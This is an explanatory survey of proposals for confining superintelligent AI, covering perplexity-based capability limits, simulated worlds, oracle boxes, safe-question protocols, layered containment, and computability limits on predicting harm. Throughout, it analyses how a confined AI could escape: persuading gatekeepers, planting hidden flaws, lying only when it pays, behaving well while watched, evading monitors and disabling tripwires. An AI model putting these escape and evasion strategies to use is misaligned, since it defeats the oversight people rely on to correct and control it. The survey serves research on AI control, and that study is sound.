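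Self-modification causes a further problem. A policy in these models is a fixed rule, even if it responds to experience in elaborate ways. A real system might edit its own code or help to train its successor, and a proof about the old version wouldn't automatically apply to the new one. A designer has to prevent such changes, prove that the guarantee still holds after them, or check the new version again.

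### Perplexity as a measure of ability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested perplexity, which developers can compute for real systems, as the shared measure. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

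Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,-\frac{1}{N}\left(\log_2 p_1 + \dots + \log_2 p_N\right)}$$

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four successive tokens that occurred. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which average 2, so the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that assigned probability 1 to every token that occurred would have a perplexity of 1.

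The average in the exponent is the *log-perplexity*, or *loss*. It is also the number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model, so better prediction allows shorter storage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of text. AIXI rests on a related idea, since it predicts by favouring short programs. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures and proposed that developers agree not to cross a set limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

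The figures are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If a model gives a ten-word sentence a total probability of $2^{-20}$, its perplexity is 4 when the sentence has ten tokens but only 2 when it has twenty. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, though the companies would still have to use the same test text.

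Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing the loss figures of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

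凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his examples of loss not tracking overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss set between those two models would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

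OpenAI's published figures support this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and it fell substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as ability at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially since a limit would push companies to put more effort into everything it didn't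 cover.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

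He would therefore track loss together with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most directly relevant of these to a container that relies on people watching the system, and perplexity does not measure it.

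## Proposals for confining a superintelligence, 2010 to 2019

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that developers create the first human-level AI systems, and the more intelligent ones that followed, in a simulated world. The systems could act freely there but could not act on the physical world. People would study them in many different surroundings before deciding whether to trust them and let them out. Chalmers called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", where a singularity is a rapid series of improvements in which each generation of AI systems designs a more intelligent one.

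According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), an account of an earlier talk, Chalmers expected superintelligent systems to come from simulated evolution. He called direct programming "really hard", learning "still hard" and copying a human brain in software "not extendible". Evolution needs an environment, so the simulation would have both produced the systems and confined them.

### The trouble with watching a sealed world

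Chalmers doubted that anyone could achieve his ideal of a world that leaked no information. Such a world would satisfy noninterference, the condition that nothing the confined party does changes what an outsider sees, so nobody could observe it. Once people look in, information gets out and affects them. People also control the exit, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out what would make its observers let it out. It could do this without a conversation, by choosing its behaviour to suit whoever was watching.

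Chalmers concluded that information must also be kept from leaking into the simulated world. He argued that observers should not talk to the systems or tell them anything about people, and that the world should contain as few signs of a designer as possible. Today's language models fail this condition even before they are confined, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Chalmers thought that even a system given no such information might suspect it had designers and plan accordingly. He judged that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed.

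Chalmers still recommended confining early systems to a simulated world. People would first only observe them, then allow limited communication, and later give a well-behaved system a physical body and access to its own code. Simulating a world in detail would take so much computing power that the systems could improve themselves only so far, but Chalmers thought this might be a good thing, since people could examine early systems without worrying about runaway improvement. If people disliked what they saw, they might have no right to switch the simulation off, because erasing a population of conscious beings could amount to genocide. They could instead slow it down while they worked on other systems.

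In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers wrote that the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed simulations. He imagined superintelligent beings running millions of simulated universes unwatched and collecting statistics at the end. The statistics would still be an output, but the experimenters would choose their form in advance, leaving a simulated mind much less room for a message. They would also reveal much less about whether a particular system was safe to release. Watching a system also gives only weak evidence of its safety, since a system that suspects it is being watched may behave well only until it is outside.

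### Yampolskiy's safe questions

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to turn Chalmers's ideal into a workable procedure. He defined the AI Confinement Problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation. *The AI containment problem*, his version for general readers, takes its distinction between channels and its rules for controlling them directly from Lampson's work on hired programs. Unlike Chalmers's ideal world, which lets nothing out, Yampolskiy's definition allows approved exchanges, so a designer has to decide what to approve.

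Yampolskiy ranked levels of communication with a confined AI from completely free to none at all. He recommended a level in between, at which people ask only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI's help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising, and each would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer is one bit, and a wrong answer would delay the cure by about three years.

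This protocol's main strength is that people can work out the worst case beforehand. Suppose that exactly one of the cures works and that testing the other does no harm. A scientist who tosses a coin picks the wrong cure half the time, so the average delay is a year and a half. An AI that always tells the truth removes the delay, and one that always lies raises it to three years, which is the most damage any answer to this question can do.

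The best case is also modest. A truthful answer saves an average of 1.5 years when there are two candidates, 13.5 years when there are ten, and about 1,500 years when there are a thousand. But nobody would spend 1,500 years testing cures one after another, so people could not realistically find that last answer by themselves, and the question is no longer safe. The protocol therefore rules out the questions for which people most need a superintelligence.

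A panel of experts would review every question, and only simple programs with no power to release the AI would communicate with it directly. A simple program can't be persuaded, although it may contain flaws. Yampolskiy argued that the protocol would prevent leaks even if the AI knew exactly how it worked. His argument applies only while the rules stay the same. After a year of excellent answers, the people in charge may want longer replies to harder questions, and they have the authority to allow them.

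Yampolskiy claims in his abstract only that the protocol "might delay" harm while people benefit from the system. Armstrong and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems*, repeat that long-term, secure confinement is unlikely and hope to gain "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. They ask whether precautions could reduce the risk enough to make it permissible to run a superintelligence in confinement, even though running it freely would not be.

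### Precautions for an oracle

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines how to control an oracle AI, which affects the world only by answering questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) summarises the methods in three groups: limits on what the oracle can do, checks on how it behaves, and ways of shaping its motives.

The first limit is the physical box, which might be a metal cage that blocks radio signals, buried in a concrete bunker, with no moving parts for the oracle to control. Armstrong preferred crude barriers to sophisticated ones because an oracle might defeat an advanced electronic lock but "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs".

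Operators could also restrict the oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow any attempt to manipulate them. They could reset it after every run to prevent some kinds of long-term planning, or run it in one virtual machine inside another. Armstrong ranked restricting the oracle's input as the least useful of these measures. A superintelligence could infer a great deal from the wording of a question, and the people asking it couldn't tell how much they had revealed. This is a problem for Chalmers's approach, which depends on keeping the system ignorant of people.

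Of these checks, Armstrong rated verifying a random sample of answers highest. People would ask only questions they could eventually solve themselves, and would choose which answers to verify after the oracle had answered, so it could not behave differently on the test questions. If they verify 1,000 answers and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three answers in a thousand are wrong.

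Verifying a sample of answers is reassuring if an oracle makes honest mistakes at random. But an oracle with harmful aims might lie only once in 100,000 answers, when a lie would gain it the most. People who verified 1,000 of those answers would have a 1% chance of catching the lie.

Operators could also leave something tempting in a place the oracle is forbidden to enter and see whether it goes there. Armstrong thought such traps important during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise them. Another check is to ask several oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A lie would then succeed only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if their designs and motives differ. The check is less reliable with copies of a single model, since they might arrive at the same lie independently.

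Armstrong expected the largest gains to come from work on an AI's motives, because he thought people already understood physical restrictions fairly well. In his view, developers can use rewards to train a system to behave safely much more easily than they can write down a goal that guarantees safe behaviour, but a written goal is easier to check than the complex result of training. Later researchers designed oracles whose goals give them less reason to influence their readers.

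Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides control methods into *capability control*, which limits what a system can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes its goals. Chalmers's virtual world, Yampolskiy's safe questions, and the oracle's cage and three permitted answers are all forms of capability control. Giving a system the goal of staying in the box and answering truthfully would be motivation selection. According to the encyclopedia article *AI capability control*, Bostrom recommends capability control only as a supplement to alignment, because a more intelligent system is better at finding flaws in its restrictions.

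### Is a confined oracle strictly safer?

Armstrong claims that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AI systems, and the 2017 chapter with Yampolskiy repeats the phrase. The simplest case for the claim is that a free system can send every message an oracle can send, and can do other things besides. If $A$ is the set of answers open to the oracle and $B$ is the set of all actions open to the same system when free, then $A$ is part of $B$, and

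$$\max_{a \in A} \text{harm}(a) \;\le\; \max_{b \in B} \text{harm}(b).$$

The oracle's worst case is therefore no worse than the free system's. But the two may be equal if one sufficiently persuasive answer would get the oracle released, since its worst case would then be whatever it did after release. The argument shows that the oracle is no more dangerous than the free system, but not that it is "strictly safer".

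The comparison also assumes that people react to a message the same way whether or not the system is in a box. They may instead trust a boxed system more, check its answers less carefully, or build a more powerful system than they would otherwise have dared to. Each of these reactions increases the harm a given answer can do, so the inequality no longer shows which arrangement is safer overall.

Armstrong also argues that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a free system they built to have their own values, but would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers questions accurately. This specification is much shorter than a full set of human values, so Armstrong expects it to be much easier to meet.

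He is surely right that staying in a box is easier to specify than a good society. But accurate answering is harder to specify than it looks. If a health minister asks for the cheapest way to shorten hospital waiting lists, a plan that works because some patients die before their appointments might be an accurate answer. To exclude that plan, or at least to make the oracle mention the deaths, the designers have to tell it what people care about, and the groups may start to disagree again.

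### Influence on the people who read the answers

Persuasion is the most obvious way for an oracle to affect its readers. Armstrong points to Yudkowsky's role-plays, in which a person playing the AI sometimes persuaded the gatekeeper to release it. A superintelligence should be more persuasive than a person and would have more to offer. Choosing an unselfish gatekeeper may not help, since the oracle could promise to end poverty or disease, and the promise might even be true.

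An oracle can also do harm without anyone intending to release it. It might supply a valuable design with a hidden flaw that its readers can't detect. Or people might depend on its answers so heavily that they no longer dare to switch it off. Dependence is a difficult problem for the designer because it can develop even when every answer is correct and every rule is obeyed. Keeping some human experts in practice would help preserve the option of switching the oracle off, but it means paying people to do work that the oracle could do better.

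Restricting the oracle to short answers reduces the risk of persuasion most, the risk of hidden flaws somewhat, and the risk of dependence hardly at all, since a country could come to rely on a system that answers only "yes" or "no". The restriction also rules out the designs and explanations that people would want from an oracle.

### Containers for testing

By 2016 some researchers wanted confinement mainly to make testing safe. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person at most mental tasks. A careful team would test its AGI thoroughly before using it, but the tests could be dangerous, partly because the system might persuade its operators to do something harmful.

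The trade-off between isolation and usefulness is less severe when a container is used for testing. The container needs to let out only enough information for researchers to learn how the system behaves, rather than cures or inventions, and it has to work only until they have finished.

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues split the work into seven problems: 

- predicting what the AI might be able to do
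- balancing security against ease of use
- choosing the mechanisms that enforce confinement
- handling sensitive information
- allowing for human behaviour
- setting tripwires, which detect dangerous behaviour and stop the system
- making sure that a single fault does not bring down the whole container

They found that these problems interact. For example, an alarm should show the operators what the AI was trying to do, but a detailed record of the attempt might contain a message the AI wrote for the operators, so the alarm may have to leave out some details. Tripwires also need protection from the AI, and internal barriers could stop it from finding or disabling them.

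Babcock and colleagues also searched a public database of security flaws for the main products used to isolate software. Every product they checked had critical flaws that had been discovered within the previous two years, and new flaws were being found often enough to suggest that many more remained. This is stronger evidence than an analogy with a prisoner, since a team would probably build its container from these products. Babcock and colleagues thought that people could probably find and fix every flaw easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to believe that any of the products would then withstand something more intelligent than a human.

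One proposal distinguishes light, medium and heavy containment. Under heavy containment, the AI must be unable to send any message complex enough to manipulate someone. Turchin (2021) writes in *Catching Treacherous Turn* that heavy containment is meant for superintelligence and light containment for systems of limited ability, but that a shortage of resources would push sensible researchers towards something in between. An intermediate level is worrying if nobody knows how able the system is, which is one of the main things the tests are meant to find out.

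Ease of use limits the choice further. AI researchers run their programs on graphics processors and across many machines at once, so the guidelines call for a container that supports both. Each piece of equipment it supports is another possible source of flaws, but researchers won't use a container that can't run their programs. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommended building a prototype from existing tools and documenting it so that other teams could use it easily. A ready-made container would be especially valuable to a team that built an AGI sooner than it expected, though with one in place the team might also assume it had already been careful enough.

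### Turchin's model of a nuclear plant

Turchin later collected more than 50 confinement measures into a single plan, modelled on the defences of a nuclear power plant. It has four levels:

1. The design of the AI makes it fail safely.
2. Operators limit its abilities, prevent it from improving itself and use automatic circuit breakers to stop it if it turns against them.
3. The container isolates it from the outside world.
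4. If it escapes anyway, people try to stop it from outside.

Turchin relies mainly on preventing an AI from improving itself without limit, and less on the box that confines it. Similarly, a nuclear plant depends mainly on keeping its chain reaction steady, while its outer walls and exclusion zone give weaker protection if the reaction runs away.

Detectors in a reactor register a rise in neutrons early enough for control rods to stop the reaction. Turchin wanted a similar warning of a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when a cooperative AI starts to act against its owners. An AI cannot hide its plan until it has decided to hide it, so the decision might be visible, perhaps for as little as a millisecond, to anyone able to read its thoughts. Turchin acknowledged that the internal workings of most neural networks are opaque. The analogy is also weaker here than elsewhere because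 an AI, unlike neutrons, may try to avoid detection.

Turchin thought that confinement would fail eventually and that people should therefore use a full-strength AGI only a limited number of times. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905,$$

or about 90%. For 10,000 uses it falls to about 37%. People could save uses by asking the AGI to write a simpler program for a task instead of doing the task itself.

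The advice to use the system sparingly is sound, but the 90% figure depends on knowing the risk of a single use. Being 95% confident that this risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 uses without a catastrophe, thirty times the number Turchin's example allows. The calculation also assumes that the risk of each use is independent of the others, but an AI could behave perfectly 999 times while waiting for a good opportunity to act on the thousandth.

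### Three layers that fail together

Turchin's plan and the guidelines of Babcock and colleagues both rely on combining several imperfect defences. Suppose that a container has three layers and that each one fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or once in 1,000 attempts. Three rather poor layers make a good container.

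Now suppose that the layers share a weakness. In 5% of attempts, a single cause defeats all of them at once. In the other 95%, each layer fails independently with probability $q$. Each layer must still fail 10% of the time overall, so

$$0.05 + 0.95\,q = 0.1, \qquad q \approx 0.053.$$

The chance that all three fail is then

$$0.05 + 0.95\,q^3 \approx 0.0501,$$

or about once in 20 attempts, which is fifty times as often as before. Someone who tested the layers one at a time would measure a 10% failure rate for each and have no way of telling this container from the good one. The difference appears only in tests that attack all the layers together.

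More layers do little to help, as the same calculation shows for larger containers.

| How often the shared cause occurs | All 3 layers fail | All 4 layers fail | All 10 layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% of attempts | 1 in 93 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 5% of attempts | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

If a shared cause makes every layer fail in 1% of attempts, adding layers cannot bring the failure rate below 1%. A designer who already has three layers would gain more by looking for the shared cause than by adding a fourth layer.

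Several layers of protection can fail together from a single cause. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the plant's backup generators. In an AI container, the shared cause might be a processor on which every layer runs, a mistaken assumption by the team that designed them all, or an administrator with the authority to switch everything off. Babcock and colleagues recommend using different kinds of layers so that a flaw in one product is less likely to appear in the others, though this helps more with shared software than with a shared administrator.

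The confined AI can also be a shared cause of failure. Suppose one system in ten can defeat every layer and the other nine can defeat none. Each layer again fails 10% of the time, but all three now fail together 10% of the time, and fifty more layers of the same strength would make no difference. Turchin thinks many independent measures could give a fairly high chance of containing a human-level AI but might not hold a superintelligence. He would therefore use them to stop an AI from becoming superintelligent.

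## Whether computability theory rules out containment, 2016 to 2026

Turchin and Babcock's team expected containers to fail because a clever AI would find flaws in them. In 2016, Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that containment is impossible in principle, because it would require solving a problem that no computer can solve. In the abstract of the 2021 journal version, they say only that "total containment" is impossible. The word "total" matters because the proof rules out only some kinds of containment.

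### What no program can decide

A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A *universal* Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate it, much as a laptop runs the programs installed on it.

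Turing machines are slow, but as far as anyone knows they can compute anything that any computer can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the same limit applies to intelligent machines, because they are physical devices and known physics offers no way to compute more. A superintelligence might solve a problem much faster than a Turing machine, but neither it nor a second superintelligence used to guard it could solve an undecidable problem.

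The best-known undecidable problem is the *halting problem*, the question of whether a program will eventually stop, which also prevents anyone from computing AIXI's weights. To see why no program can solve it, suppose that `Halts(p, x)` always predicted correctly whether the program p would stop on the input x. A programmer could then write:

```
Contrary(p):
    if Halts(p, p) then loop forever
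    else stop
```

When `Contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `Halts` predicts that it will stop, and it stops if `Halts` predicts that it will loop forever. `Halts` is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Half of the problem is still easy, because anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs compute. *Rice's theorem* covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No single program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property, such as printing only even numbers. The theorem does not cover whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, because that depends on the program's text and can be checked by counting.

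### The proof about harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two tasks. The function `Harm(R, D)` must say whether running the program R on the input D would harm people. The function `Control(R, D)` must then block the program if it would do harm and let it run if it would not. They assume the best case for the defenders, in which someone has already stated exactly what counts as harm. Their proof shows that `Harm` still cannot exist:

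1. Assume that `Harm` exists and always gives the right answer in finite time.
2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. Write a program `HaltHarm(T, I)` that first runs T on I and then runs `HarmHumans()`, a routine that harms people and finishes in finite time.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine affects only its own tape. `HaltHarm` therefore does harm exactly when it reaches its second step, which happens exactly when T stops on I.
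4. Apply `Harm` to `HaltHarm` with the input (T, I). It returns "true" exactly when T stops on I.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. `Harm` therefore cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, still an open problem in November 2026, is true. The conjecture has no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program would pass any ordinary test, but a perfect `Harm` would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the program is safe.

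The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but a superintelligence is one particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that the superintelligence can imitate a universal Turing machine, that its input can include anything such a machine could run, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to block it.

This assumption is the weakest part of the argument. If a machine runs every program that people give it, predicting whether it will do harm is undecidable. But a machine that *could* run any program might not do so. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, yet we can still predict a great deal about what that person will do today.

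The definition of containment is also very demanding. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything fails this test, even though it lets nothing harmful through. A strategy that blocks every harmful program also fails if it mistakenly blocks a single harmless one.

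### Proving things about one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied in February 2021 with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which argues that safety requires proofs about the particular programs people intend to run. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Developers can choose to write programs they know how to analyse.

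An example in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* itself supports this reply. Among the Turing machines with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the *busy beaver* is the one that leaves the most marks. No program can identify the busy beaver for every number of states, and in 2016 about 40 five-state machines were still unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and checked the proof by computer. But the difficulty rises quickly with the number of states. The five-state busy beaver runs for 47,176,870 steps, while the six-state record in 2016 was already more than $10^{36534}$ steps.

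CSER also suggests that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. This is harder to accept now than in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run their own code, and much of their value comes from doing so. Developers can still limit what that code can access and how long it can run. CSER acknowledges that a program may be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice. For today's neural networks, this complexity is a more serious difficulty than any limit from computability theory.

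Fox disputes the use of Rice's theorem, which the 2016 paper invokes alongside its own proof. The theorem applies only to *semantic* traits, which depend on what a machine outputs. Fox argues that containment is *syntactic*, meaning that it also depends on how the machine works. Suppose two machines always give the same harmless answers, but one of them first writes a secret on its tape and then erases it. Someone watching the tape could read the secret, so only the other machine is contained. Rice's theorem cannot settle whether such a trait is decidable, and Fox concludes that the question is open.

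Fox is right about Rice's theorem, and Lampson's covert channels are further examples of leaks that do not appear in a program's output. But the proof with `HaltHarm` does not need Rice's theorem. A program could run T on I without revealing anything and then print a secret. It would leak exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect test for leaks would solve the halting problem. Fox's kind of containment is therefore undecidable too, as long as there is some harmless way to run T. Fox suspects this, partly because of Yudkowsky's role-plays, but those are evidence about how people respond to persuasion, not about computability.

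### Building from parts that have proofs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can check every AI system for alignment. They propose building systems from a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a hundred layers always stops.

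The method works well for stopping but is much harder to apply to alignment, because harmless parts can combine to do harm. If an AI sends half of a password in one email and half in another, neither email reveals the whole password, but the two together do.

Melo and colleagues also suggest filtering a system's outputs. A *judge function* checks each output against the input that produced it. If the judge rejects the output, the system releases an approved dummy answer instead. This guarantees that every released answer satisfies the judge, whatever the model's objective. The filter may make the system slower and less accurate, and somebody still has to write a judge that captures what people want.

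The judge can check an output only after the model has produced one, so Melo and colleagues require every model to stop. A language model that stops after each answer can still run forever as an agent, if a program keeps feeding its answers back to it. Even if the judge approves each answer separately, it has not checked the sequence as a whole. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest limiting the system to about 32 final states, so that human specialists could examine each one.

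### Finite machines are decidable but hard to check

Real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem decidable for them. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ different states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than $2^m$ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker could therefore determine whether the machine halts by running it for that long.

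The same approach works for a neural network that always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and a checker could apply the judge function to the output for each one. At a billion inputs a second, this would take:

| Length of input | Possible inputs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 bits | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 585 years |
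| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years |
| 784 bits (a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels) | $10^{236}$ | $3 \times 10^{219}$ years |

A proof can cover many inputs without checking each one. The proof about the lift covered every sequence of events, and researchers have proved some properties of neural networks for whole regions of inputs.

But no checker can be both always right and always fast. Suppose a checker decides whether a program will perform a forbidden action within *T* steps. Pérez-Acle constructs a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code, performs the action if the checker approves, and otherwise does nothing. A checker that finishes well within *T* steps is therefore wrong about this program. To be right, it must take roughly *T* steps, up to a constant factor, which is about as long as running the program and watching. Pérez-Acle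 also proves that a checker that is always right needs at least about as much memory as the programs it checks.

These results assume that programs can refer to their own code and simulate other programs efficiently, as they can in ordinary programming languages. They concern the worst case, so a checker may still be fast on most programs, or answer "don't know" on the hard ones. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers, each against the program designed to defeat it, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit, and the other seven were always wrong.

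### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) extended the impossibility results to systems that rewrite themselves. It first argues that, for fixed systems, no general verifier can reject every unsafe system, approve every safe one and always work quickly. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier when inputs are unlimited.

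Melo and colleagues hoped to avoid undecidability by using machines that stop. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no program can certify safety across every possible finite computer. Safety is still decidable for one given finite computer, although the hardest cases are impractical under a standard assumption about computing time. That might satisfy a developer, since a container runs on known hardware, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system could turn into any configuration next.

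The main new theorem is about a rule that turns each version of a system into the next. It assumes that the rule depends only on what the current version computes, makes at least one safe program unsafe, and never turns a program that gives no answers into a safe one. Under these conditions, no program can decide, for every possible version, whether the next change will leave its safety unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only once it has stopped changing what it computes.

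The theorem is correct, but this conclusion does not follow. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers every input with a number zero or higher. Version 0 always answers 0. To make the next version, the rule compares the current version's answers to the inputs 0 and 1. If they match, the next version adds 1 to each of the current version's answers. If they differ, the next version always answers −1.

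This rule meets the theorem's conditions. For example, it turns a safe program that repeats its input into an unsafe one. But when version 1 always answers 1, version 2 always answers 2, and so on, the system never stops changing, and a simple induction proves that every version is safe. The theorem rules out a single test for all self-modifying systems, though a particular system may still be provably safe. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that restricting a system to a fixed set of permitted changes can mean the theorem no longer applies to it.

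In a further theorem, Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI. It therefore needs a supervisor too, and any finite chain ends with one that nobody has checked. This is a problem if the supervisor has to predict everything the other system might do. It matters less if the supervisor only has to stop certain actions, which it can do without understanding the system.

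The paper also proves that any verifier that observes a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs can be fooled, because the system can behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on the rest. This is a strong argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to a proof based on the system's code.

### Why no rulebook is complete

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who reads the code of programs written by an AI and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every entry in either must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For three simple rules, Pérez-Acle asks whether such evidence could exist for every program that breaks the rule and for every program that obeys it.

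| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A forbidden action is easy to confirm once it has happened, but no finite observation can show that it never will. The second rule is a form of noninterference that ignores timing. Two runs that have matched so far may differ later, and a run that has published less than the other may only be slower. Finite observation cannot settle the third rule, because a program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next, and one that has not answered yet may still do so.

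A second theorem explains the pattern by showing that evidence can confirm a rule about visible behaviour if and only if a finite record can establish that a program has complied, whatever it does later. Evidence can therefore confirm compliance with "file a signed report before acting", but not with "never open the safe", because the program could still open it later. Pérez-Acle recommends rules that require a visible action where possible.

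Any reliable list of permitted programs leaves out some safe ones. One such program searches for evidence that it is on the list and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A reliable list cannot include this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. This program only needs to be slightly longer than the one that checks evidence that a program is on the list.

These theorems assume that programs can express any computation and have no time limit. The gatekeeper still has a good option, which is to admit only programs from a smaller group that is easy to check. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that extend its core. It runs only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have done no harm. A container for a superintelligence could follow the same policy, though it would also reject some useful programs.

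Programs whose safety is hard to determine are rare among those generated at random. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on their length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. This is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about a superintelligence with harmful aims, which could write programs that behave safely until the test is over.

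### Predicting harm and blocking an action

All these impossibility results concern deciding in advance how a program will behave. A container can instead block a forbidden action when the program attempts it.

Suppose that the harmful step in `HaltHarm` is sending a message over the internet. Nobody has a general method for predicting whether the program will reach that step, but a gate between the program and the network can block the message without a prediction. The gate works even if T stops only after a hundred years, and if T never stops, there is no message to block. The program that tests Goldbach's conjecture is just as easy to contain, whether or not the conjecture is true.

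Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, determines which policies such a gate can enforce on AI agents that use tools such as email and payments. The gate sees each action before it takes effect and must stop every violation without interfering with an agent that follows the policy. Ray proves that this is possible exactly when every violation occurs at a definite point in the sequence of actions and the gate can recognise it from the proposed action and those before it.

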